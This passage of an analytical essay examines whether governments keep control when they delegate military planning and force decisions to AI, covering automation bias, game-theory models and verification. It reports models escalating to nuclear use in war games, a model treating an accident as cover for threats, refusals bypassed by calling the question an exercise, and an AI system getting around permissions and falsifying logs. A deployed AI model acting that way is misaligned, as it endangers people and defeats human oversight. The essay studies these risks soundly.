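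The cadets' 8.3% is probably too low an estimate for a minister. The cadets gave their own answer before hearing the AI's, whereas an official who starts by asking a chatbot has no first answer to defend. They could also see the aircraft, while a minister usually can't see the evidence behind a summary. The experiment could measure only errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. An adviser that selects the evidence is especially likely to cause errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

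### Less time, and more to approve

Speed makes checking harder even for people with good judgment. Kahn and colleagues describe the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find and identify targets. With it, twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did during the invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, it reportedly gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days. Humans are involved in both cases, but if twenty people now approve what 2,000 once prepared, each answers for a hundred times as much.

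It may seem that a more accurate system needs less checking, so that none of this matters. The number of mistakes that get past the humans is roughly

N × e × m

where N is the number of recommendations, e the share that are wrong, and m the share of wrong ones that people fail to catch. Suppose an older system makes 10 recommendations a day, 10% of them wrong, and officers miss 20% of the errors. On average, 0.2 mistakes a day get through. A newer system is wrong only 1% of the time, but it makes 1,000 recommendations a day, and officers who rarely see it fail now miss 90% of its errors. Nine mistakes a day get through, 45 times as many as before. The figures are invented, but people do seem to check reliable machines less. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

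The newer system might still be better, since each of its recommendations is more likely to be right. But the officers used to stop 80% of the errors and now stop 10%, so a promise to involve them is worth much less than when the government made it.

This can happen even when officers are careful. A commander can order staff to accept any target that the system rates above a certain confidence, and they will accept even targets they doubt. Kahn and colleagues distinguish such orders from automation bias because the fault lies with the organisation, not the person at the screen. Training staff would therefore not correct it.

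### Plans nobody can check

A person with enough time may still not understand what they are approving. Chin and colleagues give a civilian example from South Korea. In May 2026, Starbucks launched a "Tank Day" sale of tumblers on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mocking the country's democracy movement. The company's internal investigation reportedly traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. The slogan was reportedly added later, and nobody sent it back for approval.

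The minister's position would be harder in both respects. Her plan might have thousands of interdependent steps, so she could not safely remove one she disliked and would have to accept or reject the whole plan. An AI system carrying out the plan may also change it after she has signed it. She could ask a second AI to review the first, and it would probably catch some errors, but she would then need a reason to trust the second.

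Erskine and Miller quote Leins and Kaspersen's claim that no single human has the capacity to understand and oversee a complex AI system. No single human understands an aircraft carrier either, but the navy manages because its engineers each understand a part and can explain it to the others. With current AI, even a team of specialists may be unable to explain to a minister why a system preferred one plan to another.

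### Skills that officials stop using

Effective control also requires people who can do the work themselves, or at least recognise bad work. Chin and colleagues cite three randomised trials in which participants solved problems with an AI assistant, which the researchers then withdrew without warning. On fractions, these participants solved 57% of the test problems, while people who had never had the assistant solved 73%. Chin and colleagues also cite a study which found that people who had relied on AI to detect misinformation became worse at detecting it when they lost the tool.

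The same thing could plausibly happen to a general staff over twenty years, though short experiments with fractions can't show that it would. Officers who have only ever approved AI's plans might not recognise a bad one, and might be unable to write their own if the network failed. Armed forces can partly prevent this by making officers plan without AI in some exercises, much as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand. Those exercises would be slower and produce worse plans.

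AI advice can also improve people's judgment. In an article that Erskine and Miller introduce, Vold argues that it could help tired commanders by narrowing down and ranking their options. But narrowing down and ranking options also lets a planner hide one. Whether the advice helps or harms depends on whether the commander can still tell that an option is missing.

### Goals the system can count

Humans can lose control even if they check every action, because the system may influence what they are trying to achieve. Chin and colleagues warn that organisations which let AI propose their objectives tend to get objectives that are easy to measure in the short run. They also describe how Klarna, a payments company, replaced much of its customer service with an AI assistant. In its first month the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations, and it resolved routine questions in under two minutes,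 compared with eleven for staff. It did very well on those measures, but service in unusual cases got much worse, and the company went back to hiring people.

In a war, an AI system could count ships sunk or radars disabled far more easily than it could judge whether the rival's government was becoming more willing to negotiate. If the minister asks each morning what to do next, and the system always recommends actions whose results it can count, she may approve a series of successful attacks that make the peace she wants less likely. Klarna discovered its mistake within months because customers complained, but a government might not discover this one until it had lost the war.

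Chin and colleagues recommend that AI set only low-level goals, which people can check soon afterwards. For strategy, they recommend that it provide analysis without suggesting aims. The principle is sound because strategic choices are rare, so there is little data to train on and no quick way to learn that a choice was wrong. But it would be hard to apply, because an analysis that ranks threats already suggests what to attack.

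### What war games with language models can tell governments

If people check less, more depends on what the systems propose. Researchers have studied this by having language models play national leaders in simulated crises. An early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), found that most models escalated. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which summarises the study's results, some models entered arms races, a few of which ended in nuclear use, and escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Those models are long out of date, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

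*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a harsher one and told only the side that had made the move that it was an accident.

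Both sides sent nuclear signals, such as alerts and threats, in 95% of the games. Going further was less common but still frequent.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use or beyond | Reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes or beyond | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once, and no other model did. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times by accident, when the simulation raised an already extreme choice to the top of the scale.

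Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model picked one in any game, though losing models sometimes fought less hard. A planner with this tendency might offer the minister three ways to strike and no way to back down. She could choose freely among the three and still keep the pledge.

GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A government that had tested the model only in exercises without deadlines would have thought it cautious. In one game, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes and described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". An official approving the move from a one-line summary might well have thought it modest.

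These games are poor evidence of how a real government would behave. No humans took part, so we can't tell from them whether a minister's staff would have rejected the plans. There were only 21 games, and Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them "unpredictable". The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. Payne's games have no human benchmark, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

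The results may also depend on details that officials would not think important. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which models made different decisions when the researchers reworded a crisis or reran it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a game in which two fictional countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. Nine models received identical histories of the game, and only the language of the prompt varied. Some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

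Several of those models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in an academic game. War games may exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a launch to an official who asked it directly. An official could also get past a refusal unintentionally by calling the question an exercise. For a government considering delegation, the models' unreliability is probably a more useful finding than their aggression. A system that behaves well in a few tests may behave differently when the deadline or the wording changes, and both would change in a real crisis.

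### Control without approving every action

Human control need not mean that a human approves everything. An admiral can control a fleet without approving every turn of the rudder, because captains have orders that limit what they may do, they report back, and the admiral can recall them. On this view, governments could control AI better by limiting what it may do, monitoring it and having tested procedures for stopping it than by approving a stream of requests that nobody has time to consider.

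Chin and colleagues propose a definition of control that supports this. They argue that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one, as long as they can still set new goals and rebuild the means of reaching them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that delegation alone does not disempower people who keep real decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. These conceptual arguments show that delegation and control are compatible, but not that any government has combined them.

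In the island crisis, the minister could let the system jam radars within 50 kilometres of the island for six hours, but forbid it to interfere with anything on land. Its authority would then lapse unless she renewed it. A separate team with its own sensors would monitor the system and could cut its access to the jammers. She would approve fewer individual actions than under the forty-minute plan but have more effective control, because she could understand the limits in advance instead of having to judge each move as it happened.

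Experience with simpler weapons gives this approach some support. The automatic Phalanx gun fires only at fast objects close to the ship, and the crew can turn it off. In 1996 a Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down an American aircraft that was towing a practice target. The failure was serious, but the gun's narrow permissions limited the loss to one aircraft, and both people aboard survived.

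The cadets' results also help, since people who respond to how well a system has been tested can better decide how much freedom to give it. Klarna's experience supports another recommendation from Chin and colleagues, that organisations should give AI more responsibility in small, reversible steps and go back a step when results get worse. Klarna could go back because it noticed the decline and could still hire people who knew how to do the work. A state that had lost its human planners would find it harder to go back.

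Other cases show how limits fail. In 2003, errors by the American Patriot air-defence system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute them partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings, so human supervision existed but did little. After the attack on Hugging Face, a government can't rely on permissions that an AI system can get around, or on monitoring through logs that the system can falsify.

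A government could test most of this for itself before a crisis. Its trainers could plant errors in AI plans and count how many the staff caught, or order a halt during an exercise and time how long the system kept acting. They could also check whether the halt left ships and crews in danger, and whether people could carry on by hand. If staff caught most of the errors and the system stopped within a minute, the government would have good grounds to claim control, even if people hadn't approved every action individually. The tests would have to include surprise deadlines and unfamiliar wording, since both changed the models' behaviour in simulated crises.

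But stopping one's own system may not end a crisis. In Payne's games, a side that escalated by accident knew it had done so, but its opponent saw only the attack. One model's notes described its accident as useful cover for deliberate nuclear threats. If the minister's system exceeds its limits and she halts it within a minute, the rival still has to judge whether she intended what it did, and may have its own system deciding how to respond. She needs a way to tell the rival quickly that she has stopped her system, and the rival needs an existing reason to believe her.

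## Does rivalry push states to hand decisions to AI?

Tight limits on a minister's AI systems slow them down. If a rival's systems can find one of her ships, choose a weapon and fire within ten seconds, while hers must wait two minutes for an officer's approval, the ship may have sunk before the officer answers. She might loosen the limits for this reason alone, even if she would much prefer that both sides kept them.

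### When does waiting for a human lose a battle?

The delay from human approval matters more when the rest of an operation takes less time. Suppose an army needs 20 minutes to find a target, 30 to bring a weapon within range and 2 for an officer to approve the strike. Removing the officer would save 2 minutes out of 52, which is hardly worth the risk of a mistake. Now suppose AI finds the target in 1 minute and an armed drone already overhead needs 1 more to reach it. The officer's 2 minutes are now half the total. Nobody planned to remove the officer, but each improvement elsewhere made doing so more tempting.

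The speed argument is strongest in missile defence. A supersonic missile flying just above the waves may come into a ship's radar view only 30 kilometres away and arrive half a minute later, so navies accept automatic guns like the Phalanx. The argument is weakest for decisions such as whether to invade, because an army takes weeks to assemble and a minister loses little by waiting a day to decide.

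According to an opening statement to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Russia shortened its kill chain, the steps from finding a target to destroying it, by creating a specialised command to hunt artillery and supply hubs behind the front lines. Both the technology and the way Russia organised its forces contributed, according to the statement. This is evidence that speed wins battles, but much weaker evidence that removing humans is the best way to gain speed.

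If both sides speed up, neither gains an advantage, and both have less time to discover that an attack was an accident. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Code, Command, and Conflict*, warn that relying too heavily on AI in decisions could leave little room for diplomacy to stop a crisis.

### A delegation game

Suppose two states each decide whether to keep humans in charge of certain military decisions or delegate them to AI. The payoffs here are invented. If both keep humans in charge, each gets 10. A state that delegates alone gains a speed advantage and gets 12 − r, where r is the harm it suffers from using unreliable AI, such as missiles fired at its own ships. Its slower rival gets 3. If both delegate, the speed advantage cancels out and both face a greater risk of a war that neither chose, so each gets 6 − r.

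| What happens | Value to a state | r = 1 | r = 2.5 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep humans in charge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It delegates alone | 12 − r | 11 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Both delegate | 6 − r | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Only its rival delegates | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the rival keeps humans in charge, delegating is better when 12 − r > 10, which means r is below 2. If the rival delegates, delegating is better when 6 − r > 3, which means r is below 3.

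If r is below 2, each state delegates regardless of what the other does. Each ends up with 6 − r, although both could have had 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which can also arise in the race to develop AI.

If r is above 3, each state keeps humans in charge whatever the other does, and would do so without any agreement.

If r is between 2 and 3, each state does best by copying the other, so either outcome is stable. Let q be the probability a state gives to its rival keeping humans in charge. The state should do the same if

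q × (r − 2) > (1 − q) × (3 − r), which simplifies to q > 3 − r.

When r is 2.9, a state needs to believe there is about a 10% chance that its rival will hold back, but when r is 2.1, it needs to believe the chance is about 90%.

Better AI lowers r until governments no longer have a self-interested reason to keep the pledge. Suppose two governments promise to keep humans in charge while r is 4. They comply for years because neither would gain by delegating. When r falls to 2.5, each still complies as long as it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. When r reaches 1, each can gain by cheating, and if both cheat, each gets 5. More reliable AI has then left both worse off, and even with perfect AI, where r is 0, each would get only 6 if both cheated. Their compliance when r was 4 is weak evidence of what they would do when r is 1, though their diplomats may have concluded from it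 that the pledge works.

This holds only if the value of mutual delegation rises no faster than r falls. Better systems might also be less likely to start a war by accident, and if that brought the value of mutual delegation close to 10, the pledge's collapse would matter much less. But some of the danger would remain even without errors, because two systems that did exactly what their commanders had ordered could still escalate a conflict faster than anyone could negotiate.

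The two states' AI systems may also differ in quality. If r is 1 for Washington and 4 for Beijing, Washington delegates and gets 11. Beijing keeps humans in charge and gets 3, because delegating would give it only 2. Beijing would then want a pledge more than Washington would. It would also have a strong reason to improve its AI, or to persuade itself that its AI was already good enough.

### What the American military is doing

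On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to expand the use of drones and robots across the US military. It is separate from a smaller command of nearly the same name that US Southern Command set up in April. A memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating, and 7 January for the Pentagon to send Trump its choice of commander (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

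Vincent reports that the command needs authorisation from Congress. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* holds that Trump could create it under existing law, although the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may require legislation. The Pentagon's latest budget request included $53.6 billion for autonomous drone platforms, according to Military Times' *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (2026).

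The new command is weaker evidence of a rush to remove humans from decisions than its name suggests. Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) quotes Hegseth as saying "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", but he was complaining about how slowly the Pentagon buys equipment. The November memo likewise describes the command's mission mainly as building large numbers of cheap unmanned systems.

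Using drones in large numbers also pushes armies to delegate, however, because an army that needed a pilot for every drone would save very little. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) relays the Pentagon's claim that it has already sent thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East. If the Pentagon wants many more without hiring a pilot for each, the machines will have to do more by themselves, even where a few seconds make no difference.

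US policy leaves room to hand decisions about the use of force to AI. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon distinguishes semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons supervised by an operator, and fully autonomous weapons. A commander could plausibly call the level of human judgment "appropriate" for any of the three.

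On 5 June 2026, Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. He gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or weakened commanders' judgment. The 90 days ended in early September, apparently without a published revision.

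Some senators want firmer rules. The Senate's draft defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, or to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The draft doesn't explain what that judgment would involve, and in June it had not reached the Senate floor.

The most worrying American change may be in testing. Governments act on their estimate of r, and they need tests to estimate it well. Military Times reports that in 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent testing office from 126 civilian jobs to 30. Congress's auditors found that the office now watches only 15 of about 110 active programs on one fast-track purchasing route. Other offices also test weapons, but a military that tests less can delegate because it thinks r is 1 when it is 4.

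### What the Chinese military is doing

Chinese officers and officials call their military's adoption of AI "intelligentization". Mishra and colleagues trace how Beijing made it part of Xi's plan to modernise the armed forces by 2035. They also describe researchers at Xi'an Technological University who used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to generate military simulations without human help. Such simulations could shape planning, but a university project doesn't show what commanders allow AI to do in the field.

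Some Chinese military writers have taken the speed argument further. The analyst Elsa Kania reported in 2017 that several expected a battlefield "singularity", a point at which human thinking could no longer keep up with the pace of combat. The Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military described a concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which networks using AI would quickly find weak points in American forces so that Chinese units could launch coordinated strikes on them. The report is a rival's interpretation of Chinese doctrine, and the Pentagon has a reason to overstate the threat because it has to justify its budget.

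Doubts about its officers' judgment give China another motive to delegate decisions to AI, one that is less important to the United States. China has not fought a major war since 1979, and its own military press has complained that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. A government that doubts its officers gives up less by replacing their judgment with a machine's.

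Beijing stresses restraint in its public diplomacy. Its UN position paper on military AI calls for safety and control, though Mishra and colleagues found no formal Chinese equivalent of the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Both militaries endorse human control while building forces that could operate with less of it. Each can read the other's speeches about speed, and if r is between 2 and 3, those speeches could lead both to delegate decisions to AI simply because each expects the other to.

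### Why a rival cannot see who decided

A drone looks the same on radar whether an officer or software chose its target. Satellites can be used to count drones and photograph their hangars, but not to find out whether anyone must approve an attack. Even if inspectors could read the software, they would learn only how one copy was set up that day, and an update could change all the others overnight. A machine's decision can also look like a person's if an officer presses "approve" without reading the request.

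Outsiders can sometimes detect when a state has delegated a decision to AI, but they can almost never confirm that a human was in control. If a system responds to an attack in a fifth of a second, no human approved that response. If it responds after two minutes, an officer may have considered the response carefully, or the system may have been programmed to wait. A drone that keeps attacking after the enemy has jammed its radio has no human controlling it at that moment, though someone may have selected the target earlier.

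Proposed checks rely mostly on records. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that states keep tamper-proof evidence of the human decision behind each attack. A government would record what the operator saw and ordered, then compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that would come out different if anyone altered the record. It would give the hash to an outside body at once but keep the record secret. If another state later disputed the attack, the government could show investigators the record, and they could check that it matched the hash.

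This would prove that nobody had changed the record since the government deposited the hash, but not that the record was accurate to begin with or that the operator understood the request. A government could also leave out its worst attacks. And the check would come after the event, but a minister in a crisis needs to know within minutes whether a human on the other side ordered the strike.

Other measures would make human control easier to believe without proving it. States could let foreign officers observe exercises in which commanders have to stop their own systems. They could also build weapons that won't fire without a code held by a human, as the United States has done with many of its nuclear weapons. A code works best for rare and deliberate attacks. The crew of a gun that must stop a missile in thirty seconds would have to enter the code in advance, and the gun could then fire without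 further human approval. Checks on computing power can't replace these measures, because they concern how states develop AI rather than who gives the order to fire.

How much these checks could achieve depends on r. Between 2 and 3, a state needs only enough confidence that its rival is holding back, and even imperfect evidence may provide it. Below 2, confidence isn't enough, because a state gains by delegating even if it is certain that its rival will not. It would have to fear punishment. If d is the chance of getting caught and c the cost of the punishment, the state keeps its promise only when

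d × c > 2 − r.

When r is 1 and the chance of getting caught is 10%, the loss from punishment must be greater than 10, the full value of mutual restraint.

### Reasons to expect humans to stay in charge

Rivalry has not always pushed armed forces to automate. Commanders like to make decisions themselves, and rulers guard their authority over commanders. The Chinese Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the army, and Xi has removed many senior officers whom he distrusted. He is unlikely to welcome software that could start a war without his approval.

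But distrust of subordinates can also lead a ruler to hand decisions to machines. If he fears that his generals will disobey, he might prefer a system that he controls from the capital. Taking authority away from the generals would protect his own, and it would leave fewer people able to refuse a bad order.

Armed forces also reject tools that don't work. In 1985 the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that used radar and a computer to aim, after spending about $1.8 billion. Tests had shown that it didn't improve on existing weapons enough to be worth the cost. The Soviet threat that had justified the gun was as serious as ever, but rivalry alone didn't make the Pentagon keep a bad weapon. This matches the case in the game where r is high and the government knows it. The Pentagon has since cut its independent testers, which makes the example less reassuring.

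Nuclear weapons provide the strongest evidence that humans can keep control under time pressure. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in about thirty minutes, and the president might have ten minutes or less to decide how to respond. Both superpowers have had false alarms, and both still leave the decision to launch to people. Even Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership, relied on officers in a bunker to give the final order. Soviet planners reportedly considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

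In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. Time pressure led him to delegate the decision to people rather than machines, but the United States had no machine it could have trusted with it. His choice is therefore weak evidence of what a government would do if it had such a machine.

Nuclear launch is also the case where the game most clearly predicts that humans will stay in charge. A single false launch could destroy the country that made it, so r is enormous. A state whose submarines can retaliate weeks later gains little from speed. States have kept humans in charge where removing them risked the most, which gives little reason to expect the same restraint where mistakes would do less damage.

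### Planning and cyber operations

Commanders' pride and their dislike of bad tools don't protect planning very well from being handed to AI. A general who receives an AI system's plan still signs it and gives the orders, so he may not feel that he has surrendered any authority. He also can't easily tell whether the tool is bad. People can see when a gun misses, but if a campaign goes badly, the cause could be the plan, the weather or the enemy. If it goes well, nobody learns whether another plan would have avoided the fighting. So r may be high for planning even though it looks low.

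American rules also cover planning less closely than weapons. The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which seems to leave out most planning software. The Senate's draft would also require human judgment in planning attacks, but it doesn't define that judgment, so a general's signature might be enough.

The directive also excludes autonomous cyberspace capabilities. In cyber defence, malicious code can spread through a network before an analyst has opened the alert. Companies and governments already let software block such attacks without human approval, and few people object, because a wrongly blocked connection is easy to restore. Automated defence becomes riskier if it also disables the computers that the attack came from, which may belong to a hospital in a third country.

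Attackers usually have less reason to hurry. An intelligence service may spend months gaining secret access to a foreign network, and an AI's mistake could expose that access in a second, so its officers have good reason to keep control. Still, governments have already loosened human control over cyber operations to save time. In 2018 Trump made it easier for the defence secretary to approve such operations without a long review by other departments. This moved decisions from many people to fewer, but a government that finds those few too slow could hand the decisions to software for the same reason.

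A state may also bear only a small share of the damage its cyber weapons cause. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, malware aimed at Ukraine that contained no AI but spread without further instructions. It cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion. Some victims were Russian, but most of the losses were outside Russia. If an AI system did something similar, r would include only the damage to the state that released it, which might be too little to make that state keep a human in charge.

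## Can an agreement survive a shift in relative power?

Two states could sign an AI agreement as near equals, and one could become much stronger within a few years. The stronger state might then leave because it could get more without the deal. If the weaker state expected this, it might leave or attack before the gap in power grew.

### Why an honest promise may not be enough

James Fearon explained this commitment problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War destroys things that both sides value, so a settlement that both prefer to fighting should nearly always exist. Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and a reason to lie about it. Or they may find a settlement they both prefer to war but be unable to promise credibly to keep it.

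To illustrate the second reason, suppose two states share something worth 100 a year for ten years, and a war would settle for good which state gets it. If they fight today, each has an even chance of winning the full 1,000 and loses 10 to the fighting either way, so each can expect 500 − 10 = 490. An equal split every year would give each state 500, so neither has a reason to fight.

Now suppose both know that from next year one of them would have a 90% chance of winning. By then 900 will be left, and the rising state could expect 0.9 × 900 − 10 = 800 from a war. It will therefore demand at least 800, leaving its rival at most 100. Even if the rising state gave up all of this year's 100 to keep the peace, the declining state would get at most 200. It could expect 490 from fighting now, so it attacks. The rising state would gladly promise an equal split for all ten years, and might mean it,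 but nothing would force it to keep that promise next year.

If the rising state's chances were going to increase only to 55%, it could compensate the other state by conceding most of this year's share, and both would avoid the war. Powell (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power are behind all three of the commitment problems Fearon described: preventive war, attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and bargaining over things that affect future power. Bargaining over AI is often of this last kind. If Beijing asked for advanced chips in return for restraint, supplying them would also make China stronger in the next negotiation.

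A state that expects its rival to build superintelligence first is in the position of the declining state. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument and concludes that commitment problems significantly raise the risk of a pre-emptive war before anyone builds superintelligence. The declining state might also choose sabotage or a reckless programme of its own. The state that expects to lead can't easily reassure its rival, because its promises would have to bind a later government with far more power and perhaps different leaders.

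Nuclear weapons make this kind of attack less likely by making war more costly. In the example, once war costs each side more than 155, the declining state does better to wait, because the rising state will also want to avoid a war next year. But this assumes that war stays just as costly for the rising state. If AI let the rising state disarm its rival and win next year at no cost to itself, the declining state would attack today unless war cost it more than 310.

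### Why a pause might have a time limit

An agreement to stop developing more capable AI seems to avoid the problem, because the gap between the two sides stays the same if neither advances. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, argues that power can shift anyway. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches it from the leader:

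follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, about 10.6% in Gan's main example. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first. If only the leader stops, the follower slows as it gets closer because it has less left to learn from the leader. The follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap, so a leader could pause alone for up to a year and still be ahead.

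Now suppose both agree to stop capability research and continue only safety research. Gan's example values this at 2.5 to each country. An open race is worth 1.0 to each. A country that secretly resumes, and gets away with it, receives 3.2, while its waiting rival gets 0.6. The countries pay for monitoring that would discover a secret programme at an average rate of m times a month. A discovery helps only if it comes within the response window w, the time the other country has to act before the cheat has gained its advantage. The chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then resumes too, and the cheat gets only 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if

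e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0, which gives m ≥ 0.383 / w.

Monitoring costs each country 27m in the example. Neither will pay more than 1.5, which is how much better the agreement is than a race, so m can't be higher than 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if w is at least 6.9 months. With a shorter window, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains from cooperating.

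The window gets shorter because computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in the example. A follower that cheats in the second year starts with the same frozen models as one that cheats in the first, but it has many more chips, so it reaches the leader's level sooner.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (discoveries per month) | Value of the agreement after paying for it | Better than a race (1.0)? |
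|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, the last date at which cooperation can be sustained. At month 24, monitoring could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for it. A government that tracked only the capability gap would get no warning of this, because the gap hasn't changed. Inspectors would also have to get faster, because taking ten months to find a secret programme is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

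In this model, an agreement can deter cheating without reliably catching it. At the start, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable has only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. A government that saw a successful breakout as a national disaster would want much better odds, and would have to pay for more monitoring to get them.

### How far to trust the figure of 18.9 months

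The figure is worth very little as a forecast. Gan describes the date as a boundary that follows from chosen inputs, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. The paper is also a single-author preprint from November 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check it. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and says he checked all of it.

Those inputs include payoffs unsupported by evidence, a planned pause of 36 months, and governments that respond immediately when they discover cheating. Gan assumes that monitoring never gives a false alarm, and he doesn't count the secrets it might reveal among its drawbacks. The model of AI progress determines the follower's window, but Gan assumes 12 months for the leader's. He also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat in itself. In the example, a leader that waited out the whole pause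 while the follower cheated would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is enough to do lasting harm.

Changing the assumptions moves the date a long way.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Responding takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
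| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the model stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries also do, and verify, equal safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader | Never |
| The two are equal, and a year's secret progress is decisive | 12.4 |

If chips accumulate during a pause, a cheat who starts later can move faster. That general point is more believable than any of these dates. Gan designed the paper partly to test a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Five years is much longer than any period in the table.

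Many observers put China only months behind the United States, so the results for close rivals could lead American officials to conclude that they should widen their lead before they negotiate. Gan calculates that halving the rate of diffusion would add almost three months to the follower's catch-up time. But Beijing would see chip controls and tighter security as the start of the shift in power that it fears.

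Gan also replaces his mild assumptions about danger with those of the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which a race would have about an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than respond to cheating by racing. Its threat to race is therefore not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters the follower from cheating. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. A government whose only punishment for cheating is to race can therefore be too afraid of losing control of AI to enforce an agreement. It would need a punishment that didn't add to the danger, such as sanctions or sabotage.

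Gan assumes that computing power will keep growing, but a treaty could restrict it. If states stopped adding chips during a pause, a state that cheated late would have no more chips than one that cheated early, and the window would stay open unless someone found better algorithms.

### A detailed design for a halt

The most detailed design for such a treaty is the draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, or individual computer calculations. States would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24, while smaller runs would be unrestricted. These limits are strict enough to forbid training another model like R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations and released in early 2025.

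To enforce the limits, states would have to find nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and their own spies. Nobody could keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would need physical access to the chips to check that their owners were running existing models and not training new ones. The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and each could use its own intelligence services to check on the other.

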